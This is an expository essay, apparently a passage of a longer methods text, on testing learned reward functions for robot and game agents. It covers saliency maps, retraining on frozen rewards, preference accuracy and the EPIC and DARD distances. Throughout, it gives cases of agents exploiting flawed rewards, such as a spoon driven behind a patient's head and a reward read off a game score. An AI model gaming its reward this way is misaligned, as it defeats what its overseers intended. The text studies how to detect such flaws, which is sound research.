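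In one experiment in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020), an agent on a small grid earned 1 for reaching a goal block and 0 otherwise. The learned reward function compared the pictures before and after each move. It needed both to calculate the reward correctly, because the agent covers the block when it reaches it. But the saliency map showed that the learned reward depended almost entirely on the second picture, which suggested that the function had learned to give 1 whenever no goal block was visible.

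The researchers used handmade pictures to test the explanation that the map had suggested. When they removed the goal block, the reward was close to 1, though the agent had reached nothing. When they showed two blocks and the agent reached one of them, the reward was close to 0. These results confirmed the explanation.

Agents trained on the faulty reward did almost as well as those trained on the true reward, including in a version of the grid with two goals. In that version, reaching a goal earned about 0 and every other move earned slightly less, so reaching a goal was still the best choice. The fault would matter if the grid contained an object that deleted the goal blocks, because the agent would then go straight to that object. So a saliency map can show what a reward responds to without showing whether the agent's behaviour will suffer.

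Another map showed that a learned reward for the video game Seaquest depended on the score shown on the screen. Christiano and colleagues had blacked out the score in their own game experiments to prevent this. Michaud and colleagues fitted their rewards to the true reward instead of to preferences, so their examples don't show how common such shortcuts are in preference learning. They also warn that a map that shows nothing suspicious can create a false sense of security.

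An accurate sensitivity map can still be misleading, as the spinning arm shows. The learned reward rose only slightly with joint speed, so a map wouldn't make speed look important, but speed varied enormously during the spin. Suppose a reward falls by 1 for every metre between the arm and the target, and rises by 0.01 for every radian per second of joint speed. It is 100 times as sensitive to distance as to speed. But if the distance can change by only 0.2 m, reaching the target adds 0.2 to the reward, while spinning at 50 radians per second adds 0.5. Tien and colleagues found the cause by looking at the range of each input as well as the reward's sensitivity to it.

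*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) found a related problem inside language models. It calculated how much each component of two reward models seemed to contribute to the score, then replaced the component's activity to measure how the score actually changed. The apparent contributions did not predict the actual changes, with rank correlations of −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other.

Changing the behaviour is a more direct test than changing the pixels. In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024) take a run, branch off from one of its states with different actions, and show the average reward of both versions. For the drawer, a researcher could restart the simulator with the hand on the handle, make the gripper slip, and check whether the reward falls. Wehner et al. found that such pairs helped a neural network predict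 the learned reward on new runs, but they didn't test whether the pairs help people.

Another approach is to learn a reward function that people can read. *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (2023) fits a decision tree to human preferences, so a researcher can inspect the limited number of branching decisions that lead to each reward.

### A short inspection protocol

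- Let a program choose the rollouts at random before anyone watches them, with the same number from every training run, including the runs that went badly. Publish all of them.
- Film each rollout from at least two angles, one of which the people who labelled the training clips never saw. Add a close-up of the gripper in slow motion, and print the contact force on the screen if the simulator records it.
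- Plot the learned reward for every rollout, and for a few staged failures such as a false grasp or a slipping gripper.
- Have two people describe each fault separately, in words and with a time, such as "the gripper slips off the handle at 3.2 seconds and goes back". Count the rollouts with each fault, and give the upper limit $p_{\max}$ for any fault that neither person saw. Christiano and colleagues did something like this for a driving game, where they reported that the agent kept level with other cars for much of the time but became confused when the background changed.

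## From better behaviour to a better reward

Jerk, path length, the votes of blinded judges and the faults that show up on film all describe a policy. Papers on reward learning usually want to conclude something about the reward. Suppose two methods each produce an arm that opens the drawer in 90% of rollouts, and method A's arm moves with a quarter of the jerk of method B's. The conclusion that method A learned a better reward rests on four premises:

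1. The difference in jerk is real, so it recurs across training runs.
2. The reward caused the difference.
3. The people or the program that labelled the clips preferred smoother motion.
4. The learned reward would produce smooth motion again if a new agent trained on it.

If all four are true, method A's reward is closer to what the labellers wanted, at least on smoothness. Measuring jerk more carefully helps establish only the first.

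### Changing only the reward

To check that a difference recurs, a researcher compares training runs rather than rollouts, as with success rates. Five runs per method can be enough if the gap is wide. Ten agents can be divided into two groups of five in 252 ways. If all five of method A's agents are smoother than all five of method B's, only that division and the same division with the methods swapped give so large a gap, so the p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008.

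Luo and colleagues obtained this p-value in their study of a robot that opens the wrong drawer. Their experiment is also a good model for showing that a reward caused a behaviour. Every run started from the same policy and used the same optimiser, meaning the reinforcement learning algorithm and its settings, for the same amount of training. Only the reward differed, and it stayed frozen throughout. Robometer and RoboReward-8B are learned rewards that score camera images, while the completion signal comes from the simulator and depends only on the requested task. The starting policy succeeded 17.2% of the time and opened the wrong drawer instead 14.1% of the time. Training changed these rates by the following numbers of percentage points:

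| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's completion signal | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer on re-rendered images | +14.1 | +1.9 |

The runs differed only in the reward, so the learned rewards must have caused the extra failures. The last row shows which part of Robometer's score was responsible. Luo and colleagues re-rendered each rollout with every object not mentioned in the instruction returned to its original place, then scored those images with Robometer. Moving the wrong drawer could no longer raise the score, and most of the extra failures disappeared. On a real arm, the policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24% of trials, compared with 10% for those trained with the completion reward.

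A reward's effect still depends on the policy that training starts from. If training penalises a policy for moving far from its starting point, the best policy makes each outcome more or less frequent according to its reward:

$$p_{\text{new}}(\text{outcome}) \propto p_{\text{start}}(\text{outcome}) \; e^{r/\beta}$$

Here $r$ is the outcome's reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5 and the reward is 0.8 for a success, 0.7 for a wrong-drawer failure and 0.2 for any other failure. If a policy starts with 17% successes, 14% wrong-drawer failures and 69% other failures, training raises successes to 35% and wrong-drawer failures to 23%, because both score well above the failures they replace. If a policy instead starts with half successes and half wrong-drawer failures, training with the same reward raises successes to 55% and reduces wrong-drawer failures to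 45%.

Before any training, Luo and colleagues used this reasoning to predict which of three block arrangements would lead Robometer-trained policies to stack the wrong cube. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% of rollouts in that arrangement and didn't rise in the other two. Likewise, a finding that one reward makes motion smoother than another holds only for starting policies and scenes like those in the experiment.

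### Crossing two rewards with two optimisers

Comparisons of preference-learning methods often change the optimiser along with the reward, and the optimiser can strongly affect behaviour. Ahn's two cube-placing agents trained on the same reward, but one agent's commands were almost eight times as shaky as the other's.

Suppose method A trained its arm using SAC with Ahn's smoothness penalty and method B used ordinary SAC, and their arms have a mean jerk of 7 and 28 m/s³. To find out where the gap comes from, a researcher can freeze both learned rewards and train new agents on all four combinations. The results might look like this:

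| Mean jerk in m/s³ (invented figures) | Ordinary SAC | SAC with smoothness penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Reward from method A | 27 | 7 |
| Reward from method B | 28 | 8 |

Write $J$ for the mean jerk, with subscripts for the reward (A or B) and the optimiser (o for ordinary, s for smooth). The average effects are

$$\text{reward: } \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(J_{Bo} - J_{Ao}) + (J_{Bs} - J_{As})\right] = 1$$

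$$\text{optimiser: } \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(J_{Ao} - J_{As}) + (J_{Bo} - J_{Bs})\right] = 20$$

The optimiser accounts for 20 of the original gap of 21, and the reward accounts for 1. A paper that compared only the two complete methods could have credited the whole gap to better reward learning.

The effects aren't always additive. If reward A had given a jerk of 12 with ordinary SAC and the other three figures were the same, switching rewards would change the jerk by 16 with ordinary SAC and by 1 with the penalty. The average, 8.5, describes neither case. The accurate conclusion would be that reward A encourages smooth motion but makes little difference when the optimiser already enforces it.

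The experiment needs several learned rewards from each method, because any one reward may be unusually good or bad. With five rewards from each of the two methods, two optimisers, and three agents for each pairing of reward and optimiser, it takes 60 training runs. The three agents that share a reward and an optimiser aren't independent evidence about the method, so the researcher should average their results before comparing the five rewards of method A with the five of method B.

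The rewards also need a common scale. SAC adds a bonus for random actions, and if the weight of that bonus is fixed, multiplying a learned reward by ten makes the bonus a tenth as large relative to the reward. The agent then acts less randomly and looks smoother, although the scaling doesn't change which behaviour earns the most reward. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Duan and colleagues, 2023) rescales its learned rewards so that the same training settings suit all of them.

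Freezing the rewards leaves out the optimiser's effect on which clips the labellers see while a reward is being learned. If the arm always moves smoothly, they see no shaky clips to reject, so the learned reward may never penalise shaking. To study this effect, the researcher would have to repeat the whole process, including the labelling, with each optimiser.

### What the labels could teach

If the crossed experiment shows that reward A produces smoother motion, the labels determine whether this counts in its favour. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes simulating labels from a ground-truth reward as standard practice. For example, *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) labels Meta-World segments by their total ground-truth reward, and *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) labels drone flights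 the same way, using a handwritten reward.

If that ground-truth reward has no term for smoothness, a scripted teacher that follows the Bradley-Terry formula picks a steady clip over an otherwise equal shaky one only half the time. A learned reward that gives the shaky clip one point less predicts that the teacher will pick the steady clip 73% of the time. Its average cross-entropy loss on such pairs is 0.81, compared with 0.69 for a reward that treats the clips as equal. By the experiment's standard, the reward that favours smoothness matches the teacher's preferences less accurately, even if the motion looks pleasant.

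It is therefore worth reading the benchmark's reward before interpreting jerk. The Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah*, the documentation for the two-legged runner, gives the reward at each step as

$$r = v - 0.1 \, \lVert a \rVert^2$$

where $v$ is forward speed in metres per second and $a$ contains six joint torques between −1 and 1. The control cost can't exceed 0.6 per step, while a cheetah running at 5 m/s earns 5. If a tremor adds 0.3 to each torque on one step and subtracts 0.3 on the next, it costs an extra 0.054 per step on average. A slow swing of the same size costs exactly as much. So a scripted teacher does slightly prefer a cheetah without the tremor, but running 0.054 m/s faster is enough to cancel the preference.

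Meta-World offers even less reason to expect smooth motion. McLean and colleagues explain that its newer rewards combine geometric conditions, such as whether the hand is close enough to an object. Each condition has a value between 0 and 1, and a common way to combine two of them, $x$ and $y$, is the Hamacher product:

$$\frac{xy}{x + y - xy}$$

When $x$ reaches 1, the product is $y$, so a condition that the arm has met no longer affects the reward. The hand can then shake freely as long as it doesn't break the condition. The designers wanted "minimally opinionated" rewards, which don't prescribe motions beyond what success requires, and they describe no penalty for large or changing actions. But the rewards favour finishing early, so a scripted teacher using them can teach an agent to hurry, which tends to increase jerk.

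The older Meta-World rewards were more prescriptive. They began as a reward for moving an object past a wall. That reward guided the gripper through a fixed sequence of steps, one of which was to rise high enough to clear any walls. The designers adapted it to other tasks by removing steps. Wherever the rising step remained, a scripted teacher would prefer a gripper that made this detour to one that took a shorter path, so a shorter path could indicate worse preference learning.

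Smoother motion could still be a sign of a more accurate reward. Errors in a learned reward can create small false peaks that make an agent move back and forth, so an agent trained on a more accurate reward might move more smoothly even if the teacher never cared about smoothness. To test this, a researcher can train agents on the ground-truth reward with the same optimiser and use their average jerk as the target. If that target is 12 m/s³, and method A's arm averages 7 while method B's averages 13, then B's arm matches the teacher's preferences more closely. Smoother motion supports the claim of better learning only if it brings the arm's jerk closer to the target.

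Human labels can favour smoothness, but that needs checking too, since labellers follow instructions and can't see every tremor. The researcher can take the labelled pairs in which both arms made equal progress and count how often the labeller chose the one with less jerk. A count of 65 out of 100 means the labels contain a preference for smoothness (p ≈ 0.003). If the count is 52 out of 100, the labels give no evidence of one, and the arm's smoothness probably came from somewhere else. The researcher can also check whether the learned reward gives the smoother clip a higher total on pairs that weren't used to fit it.

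### Training a new agent on the frozen reward

The retraining test checks whether an agent can learn the behaviour from the last version of a learned reward, without the earlier ones. The researcher freezes that version, trains a new agent on it from random starting weights, and measures the agent's behaviour.

McKinney and colleagues ran this test on HalfCheetah with a scripted teacher. Each run of reward learning used 2,000 choices between 50-step segments, collected in 50 rounds. They varied how long the original agent trained between rounds, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each reward.

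More training improved the original agents but made the retrained agents worse. Someone who judged the rewards by the original agents' performance would have ranked the settings in the wrong order.

McKinney and colleagues suggest that the clips explain this. With 8 million steps, the original agent improved quickly, so most clips showed a cheetah that already ran well. With 1 million steps, the clips were spread more evenly from poor running to good. A network fitted mostly to good running may learn to tell one good stride from another without learning to guide an agent from flailing to running. The original agent no longer needs that guidance, but a new agent does because it starts out flailing. This is a hypothesis, since the experiment changed the amount of training and did not directly change the mix of clips. In a 10 × 10 grid world, extra training did not significantly reduce the retrained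 agents' performance.

Another experiment shows another way retraining can fail. In a 20 × 20 grid, a wall with a narrow gap separates the inside half, where the agent earns reward, from the outside half. The original agents mostly stayed inside, so the clips contained little information about the outside. When McKinney and colleagues used a single reward network, some retrained agents did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When they averaged five networks trained on different samples of the choices, every retrained agent did at least as well as its original. The original agents performed about the same with one network or five.

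Averaging helps because a network can give any value to a cell it has never seen, and a single overvalued cell can mislead a new agent. As a rough illustration, suppose inside cells are worth 10, the outside has 200 unseen cells worth 0, and the network's error in each is independent with a standard deviation of 5. The chance that at least one outside cell appears to be worth more than 10 is about 99%. Averaging five independent networks reduces the standard deviation to 2.2 and that chance to less than 0.1%. The benefit is smaller in practice because real networks make similar errors in neighbouring cells and similar errors to one another.

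The largest gap between original and retrained agents comes from Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. In their PointMaze task, a small ball has to get around a wall to a goal. They tested several learned rewards, including two from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which learns from demonstrations. In AIRL, one network learns to distinguish the demonstrator's moves from the agent's, and the agent trains on the resulting reward at the same time. These are average returns under the ground-truth reward, where values closer to zero are better:

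| Reward | Agent trained alongside it | New agent, same maze | New agent, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | – | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from preferences | – | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state only | −5.4 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | −5.1 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The agents trained alongside the AIRL rewards did as well as an agent trained on the true reward, but new agents trained on the same rewards failed badly. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable for the moves the original agents made, but not for the different moves an agent makes when it starts from scratch. New agents trained on the reward learned from preferences did well, even with the wall moved. PointMaze therefore shows that a rollout can be very misleading about a learned reward, but not that preference learning is especially prone to this problem.

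### Retraining studies since 2025

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* cites McKinney's result and repeats the test. Its method starts from a flawed handwritten reward and learns a correction from preferences. New agents trained on the corrected rewards came close to the best possible performance in simulations of traffic control, pandemic restrictions and insulin dosing for a patient with diabetes. The handwritten reward may help because it still gives a new agent some guidance in situations that no clip covered.

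When training ran longer than it had during reward learning, performance held steady or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually declined in the insulin task. The paper recommends retraining for the same number of steps as before. This is sensible advice, but a reward that works only up to a certain number of training steps doesn't accurately describe what the patient needs.

Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026), in *Does Latent Context Help?*, found the opposite of McKinney's pattern. They learned rewards from 3,186 voyages by cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic, then froze each reward and trained new agents on it to sail to a destination. With one method, the agent trained alongside the reward reached its destination in 4.2% of episodes, compared with 8.9% for random moves. New agents trained on the frozen reward got there in 59.2% of episodes, so judging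 the reward by its original agent would have meant rejecting a reward that could train much better ones.

The study also shows that success in a retraining test isn't enough, because a reward can get an agent to its destination without reflecting how the captains wanted to travel. When the researchers computed routes by planning, the reward behind the 59.2% result gave routes 12 to 14 times too long, while a simpler reward, a weighted sum of features such as ice thickness, gave the most realistic ones. Yet agents trained on the simpler reward reached the destination in at most 38.5% of episodes, and this fell to 17.5% as they learned to loiter in places with high reward. New agents arrived 61.7% of the time even when trained on a score that only distinguishes the ships' real moves from an agent's, although Vaidheeswaran and colleagues don't count that score as a recovered reward.

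For the smooth arm, the retraining test should measure jerk as well as success. Suppose the original arms had a jerk of 7 and 28 m/s³. If new arms trained on the frozen rewards have a jerk of 9 and 27, the rewards contain the difference. If they have a jerk of 25 and 27 and still open the drawer equally often, the smoothness came from something in the original training that the frozen reward doesn't capture.

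A failed retraining can mean that the reward is wrong or that the optimiser failed to find the behaviour the reward scores highly. Comparing the retrained and original agents' returns under the frozen learned reward helps to tell which. If the retrained agent behaves worse but earns more learned reward, the reward gives higher scores to the wrong behaviour, as with false peaks in the grid world. If it behaves worse and earns less, the reward scores the original agent's better behaviour higher, but the optimiser didn't find it. That reward may still be poor for training.

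Restarting the policy during reward learning may also make rewards easier to retrain on. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested this with language models that go through several rounds of preference learning. Restarting each round from the same initial model and pooling the preferences from all rounds consistently reduced over-optimisation, in which a model improves under the learned reward while getting worse by the true one. For a robot, restarting would also supply new clips of clumsy behaviour, which McKinney's explanation suggests were missing, but nobody seems to have tested whether restarting helps robots.

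### Rewards that agree until something changes

A learned reward can be wrong even if an agent retrained on it behaves well in the original environment. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers outcome A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks A over C over B. As long as A is available, every agent trained or retrained on this reward goes to A. If A becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, which the user likes least.

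The rollout method gives a false positive when the learned reward is wrong but the resulting behaviour looks good. It gives a false negative when the reward is right but the optimiser fails to maximise it, so the behaviour looks bad. Both errors matter when comparing quality. Suppose people prefer a drawer opened smoothly to one opened with a jolt, and a jolt to a drawer that stays shut, but the learned reward ranks the shut drawer above the jolt. If the drawer is well oiled, the arm opens it smoothly every time and judges approve. If the drawer sticks and can only be opened with a jolt, the arm leaves it shut, even though people would prefer the jolt.

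Gleave and colleagues also give an example with two reward functions on a 3 × 3 grid, called Path and Cliff. When every move goes where the agent intends, both have the same best route, through the middle row. If the agent may slip, the best route under Cliff moves to the top row, which carries a penalty of 1 but avoids the risk of falling off a cliff, for which the penalty is 4. For a single step beside the cliff, and ignoring what happens after a fall, the detour is worthwhile once the chance of slipping exceeds 25%. Rollouts without slipping would not distinguish the two rewards, however many were run.

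The remedy is to retrain in an environment where the candidate rewards would lead to different behaviour. For the drawer, this could mean more friction in the rails, a heavier arm or an obstacle on the usual path. A random change may not be informative. In PointMaze, the preference-learned reward worked as well after the wall was moved as it had before. This is good evidence that the reward can handle a moved wall, but not that it can handle other changes, such as a slippery floor.

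*Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also shows the gap between methods growing as the environment changes, in this case in a simulated recommendation system. In the original environment, IQ-Learn performed about as well as the paper's own method, LowRank. The researchers then offered users less and less of their favourite genre, which pushed the system into situations that the training data rarely covered. For every additional 10% of time spent in such situations, IQ-Learn lost about 17 percentage points of its normalised return, while LowRank showed no significant decline.

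More varied data can rule out some of the wrong rewards before anyone trains on them. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier findings that a reward can transfer to new environments if the demonstrations come from sufficiently different ones. Its method chooses the environment for each new demonstration to reduce the number it needs. The same idea should apply to preferences. If people also compare clips of a sticking drawer, some pairs will show a jolt in one clip and a drawer that stays shut in the other, and the labels will contradict a reward that ranks the two wrongly.

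### When only the policy matters

Someone who wants one arm to open one kind of drawer may not care how good the learned reward is. McKinney and colleagues accept that if a policy only has to work adequately in its training environment, its owner can discard the reward after training. They argue that this is learning a policy from preferences rather than reward learning, with the reward serving only to aid training. PAWS and PPL openly take this approach and have no separate reward network.

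The reply is right for the owner of that arm. Low jerk and the approval of blinded judges are direct evidence of what matters to the owner, whether the smoothness came from the reward or the optimiser. But this evidence doesn't support a paper's claim to have learned a better reward, because that claim is about how other agents would behave if they optimised the same reward.

The owner may also need the reward later to train a stronger algorithm, a different arm or a policy for a drawer that sticks. If McKinney's HalfCheetah result carries over, the saved reward may be less useful for this the longer the original arm trained between rounds of labelling to reach its smooth motion.

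## Scoring a reward function without training a policy

Retraining agents on a frozen reward is slow. A researcher can instead test the reward function itself by checking whether it predicts people's choices, how close it is to a known true reward, or whether it ranks recorded rollouts as people do. These tests take much less compute, but a reward that ignores smoothness or coherence can do well on any of them if the test data contain few cases where those qualities determine which behavior is better.

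### Accuracy on held-out preferences

The simplest test is to set aside some labelled pairs before fitting, then count how often the learned reward gives the preferred clip the higher total. It needs no ground-truth reward, so it works with real people. The result is indirect and depends on the pairs in the test set, as Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023) caution in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, a review of how researchers evaluate learned rewards.

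Suppose a test set has 1,000 pairs. In 900, one arm opens the drawer and the other fails. In the remaining 100, both arms open it and people chose the smoother one. A reward that always ranks success above failure but doesn't measure smoothness gets the 900 pairs right and half of the rest by chance, for 95% accuracy. A reward that also matches people's choices on 80 of the 100 smoothness pairs scores 98%. On those 100 pairs, the two rewards score 50% and 80%, so a researcher interested in quality should report accuracy on them separately. About 85 such pairs are enough to distinguish 65% agreement from chance with 80% power.

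*Grana* (2026) uses a measure of this kind for reward models that score images. It pairs well-executed and badly executed moments of the same subtask from different rollouts and counts how often the better one scores higher. A second measure checks whether the score drops around a failure and then recovers. The paper reports both because random scores go up and down often enough to do well on the second.

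### Accurate rewards that trained bad policies

The reward that made Tien's arm spin did very well on this test. The same study had two assistive tasks with similar results, feeding a patient with a spoon and scratching a patient's itch:

| | Reacher | Feeding | Itch scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unseen pairs | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success, policy trained on learned reward | 10% | 60% | 1% |
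| Success, policy trained on true reward | 83% | 99% | 97% |
| Learned return of the first policy | 45 | 277 | 17 |
| Learned return of the second policy | 3 | 124 | 10 |

The last two rows show that the training algorithm did not fail. In every task, the worse policy had the higher return under the learned reward, so training had produced the behavior that was rewarded.

The feeding task shows how a learned reward can be accurate on recorded rollouts and still train the wrong behavior. If $x$ is the spoon's position on a front-to-back line, with the mouth at 0 and positions in front of the face negative, the true reward is $-|x|$, but the learned reward was closer to $x$. The two are equal when the spoon is in front of the face, and few if any of the recorded rollouts went behind the head. A spoon 10 cm behind the mouth earns −10 under the true reward but about +10 under the learned one,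 so the trained robot moved the spoon past the patient's mouth and behind the head.

The test pairs could not reveal this because Tien and colleagues generated them in the same way as the training pairs. They took an expert policy, replaced anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones, and compared the resulting rollouts. The 52,326 training preferences are all the possible pairs of 324 rollouts, and the 1,770 test pairs come from another 60. Adding more pairs of the same rollouts makes the accuracy look more reliable but adds no new behaviour.

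Higher accuracy did not reliably mean a better policy. On Reacher, increasing the number of preferences from 780 to 52,326 raised accuracy from 93.9% to 96.6%, but the trained policy's true return fell from −13 to −43. Rewards learned from the flawed Stoc and Skip teachers' labels were at least as accurate as rewards learned from the perfect Oracle's labels, but they produced much worse policies.

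Accuracy was a better guide on HalfCheetah, where the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, and the network receives that speed as an input. With the largest dataset, the learned reward was 99.7% accurate on validation pairs and scored the expert's running far above the running of the policy trained on it (816 against 191). That policy ran badly because of the training algorithm. Quality of execution seldom depends so heavily on one measured input. A successful scratch requires the tool to move across the skin without pressing too hard, and the network failed to learn this combination even with all the necessary measurements. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added an input that directly indicated a successful scratch.

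### EPIC, a distance between reward functions

In a benchmark with a known true reward, a researcher can compare the learned reward with it directly. Two rewards can give different numbers and still encourage the same behaviour, so simply subtracting one from the other doesn't work. Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) to ignore such differences.

EPIC begins by removing shaping, the kind of added term that changes the reward curve but not the best policy. For a move from state $s$ to state $s'$ with action $a$, it computes

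$$C(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\, m(s') - m(s) - \gamma\, \bar m$$

where $m(x)$ is the average reward for moving from state $x$ to a random state with a random action, and $\bar m$ is the average of $m$ over random states. Take the earlier example, in which a potential of 10 on the drawer handle and 0 elsewhere adds 9.9 to the reward when the hand arrives. Suppose the true reward is zero everywhere and the hand is on the handle in a tenth of the random states. For the arriving move, the four terms are 9.9 − 8.92 − 0.99 + 0.01 = 0, so the misleading jump disappears.

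The next step is to compute the correlation $\rho$ between the two cleaned rewards over a collection of moves, called the coverage distribution. Correlation ignores the scale of a reward and the position of its zero. Finally, EPIC turns the correlation into a distance:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

EPIC gives equivalent rewards a distance of 0, uncorrelated ones 0.71 and exact opposites 1. On the Hopper, a reward for running and one for backflips are about 0.71 apart. The Path and Cliff rewards have the same best route as long as the agent never slips, but they are 0.27 apart, so EPIC can detect a difference that ordinary rollouts miss. A rough version of EPIC took 17 seconds to make 25 comparisons on a simple task, while training the policies took over four hours.

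EPIC ignores any constant added to every reward. Its theory assumes tasks that never end, but when opening the drawer ends the rollout, such a constant can change which behavior is best. If the data contain only moves made before the end, EPIC gives a distance of 0 between a reward that makes the arm open the drawer and one that makes it wait at the handle forever.

### Mirage and the choice of data

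Gleave and colleagues measured the distance from the true reward in PointMaze, the task where a ball goes around a wall to a goal. They used moves from a random policy, an expert policy, and a mixture that switches between the two. The last column is the true return of new agents trained on each reward:

| Reward | Random moves | Expert moves | Mixture | Return of new agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
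| Fitted to true reward values | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | under 0.001 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

The distances for the four learned rewards agree with the returns no matter which data the researchers used. The AIRL rewards are far from the true reward by every measure, even though their original agents had performed well.

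The researchers built Mirage by hand as a bad reward that would score well on the test. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it gives more reward than the goal. Random moves rarely reach that spot and the expert has no reason to go there, so on either kind of data alone, Mirage appears closer to the true reward than any learned reward. An agent trained on it does as badly as those trained on the AIRL rewards. Mixing the two kinds of data exposes the flaw, because the expert's moves take the ball around the wall and the random moves make it stray from the route.

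Tien and colleagues found that real learned rewards can depend on the data in the same way. Their larger reward network was slightly closer to the true reward than their smaller one on the moves used for reward learning (0.21 against 0.23), but further away on the moves of policies trained on the rewards (0.71 against 0.60). Including those policies' moves in the coverage distribution therefore makes the test more reliable, but it requires the policy training that EPIC was meant to avoid.

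Gleave and colleagues also proved a limit on how much a wrong reward can cost. The return lost by following the learned reward's best policy instead of the true one's is at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2\,D_{\text{EPIC}}}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\lVert R\rVert_2$ is the typical size of the true reward. $K$ is at least 1, and grows when the coverage distribution neglects moves that the best policies make. With a discount factor of 0.99, a typical reward of 1, $K=1$ and a distance of 0.1, the limit is 160. An agent that earned 1 at every step forever would have a return of only 100. The theorem guarantees that the loss vanishes as the distance approaches zero, but at distances like those in the table it promises very little.

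### Moves that can't happen

To remove shaping, EPIC pairs each state with random other states, so it computes rewards for moves that no robot could make. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. The training data contains no such moves, so the learned reward's values for them are arbitrary.

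Their version, DARD, uses a model of the environment to choose states that the agent could actually reach:

$$C_T(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\, m_T(s') - m_T(s) - \gamma\, n_T(s,s')$$

$m_T(x)$ is the average reward of the moves that random actions would produce from state $x$. The last term, $n_T$, is the average reward for moving from a state one step after $s$ to a state one step after $s'$. It can still pair states where the second can't be reached from the first in one step, but the two states are close together. DARD then computes the correlation and the distance as before.

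On a version of Reacher, with data from random actions, a reward learned from preferences had a slightly smaller EPIC distance from the true reward (0.165) than one fitted to true reward values (0.182). But policies trained on the preference reward earned a return of 33, compared with 82 for policies trained on the fitted reward. DARD ranked the two correctly, with distances of 0.064 for the preference reward and 0.050 for the fitted one. That difference is too small to suggest that one return would be less than half the other, so DARD is more useful for ranking rewards than for predicting how well policies trained on them will do.

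DARD needs a model of the environment, although a learned one gave nearly the same distances in most cases. It also assumes that the environment will not change, so it can't detect, as EPIC can, differences that matter only after a change, such as a floor becoming slippery. DARD is also sensitive to noise when all the actions available from a state earn similar rewards. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of robots with short time steps and a smooth reward, such as distance to a goal, which describes many manipulation tasks.

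### A small distance can leave out smoothness

Suppose the true reward is the sum of a task term and a smoothness term, which vary independently over the test data with variances of 1 and 0.04. A learned reward that captures the task term perfectly and omits smoothness has a correlation with the true reward of

$$\rho = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 \times 1.04}} \approx 0.981, \qquad D = \sqrt{\frac{1-0.981}{2}} \approx 0.10$$

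if we assume that removing the shaping leaves both terms unchanged. This is about as close as PointMaze's preference-learned reward was on expert data, and its policies were excellent. But when two arms both open the drawer and have the same task total, the smoothness term alone decides which run is better, and this reward can't tell them apart.

Consider another learned reward that contains both terms plus independent random error with a variance of 0.04. Its correlation is $\sqrt{1.04/1.08}$, also 0.981, so its distance is also about 0.10. EPIC therefore gives about the same score to a reward that omits smoothness and one that includes it with some noise.

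Different data can separate the two rewards. Suppose the task term's variance is only 0.01 among successful runs, while the other variances stay the same. The distance from the true reward is then 0.53 for the reward without smoothness and 0.36 for the noisy one. Such narrow data could fail to expose a reward like Mirage, so the researcher should report the distances on both narrow and broad data. DARD may also be more sensitive to smoothness than EPIC, because comparing the actions available in one state removes much of the variation in the task term, but Wulfe and colleagues didn't test this.

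All of this requires a true reward that includes smoothness, which Meta-World's doesn't. When only human judgements are available, Gleave and colleagues suggest fitting a stand-in reward to a large set of human data and measuring distances from that. If the stand-in is within 0.10 of what people want, a learned reward is at most 0.10 farther from what they want than it is from the stand-in. The example shows that this margin is wide enough to contain the whole smoothness term.

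Wilde and Alonso-Mora make a related argument about rewards that are weighted sums of known features. Researchers often compare the learned weights with the true ones by alignment, the cosine of the angle between them. In one example, a robot drives along curves and the user cares equally about path length and squared jerk. Estimate A puts 40% of the weight on path length and 60% on jerk, and estimate B does the reverse, so both have an alignment of 0.98. On the way to one goal, the best path under A gives the user 0.08 less reward than the user's optimal path, and the best path under B gives 0.52 less. On the way to another, A's path gives 0.17 less and B's is optimal. Alignment doesn't distinguish the estimates, and the reward collected on one route doesn't predict which estimate will do better on another.

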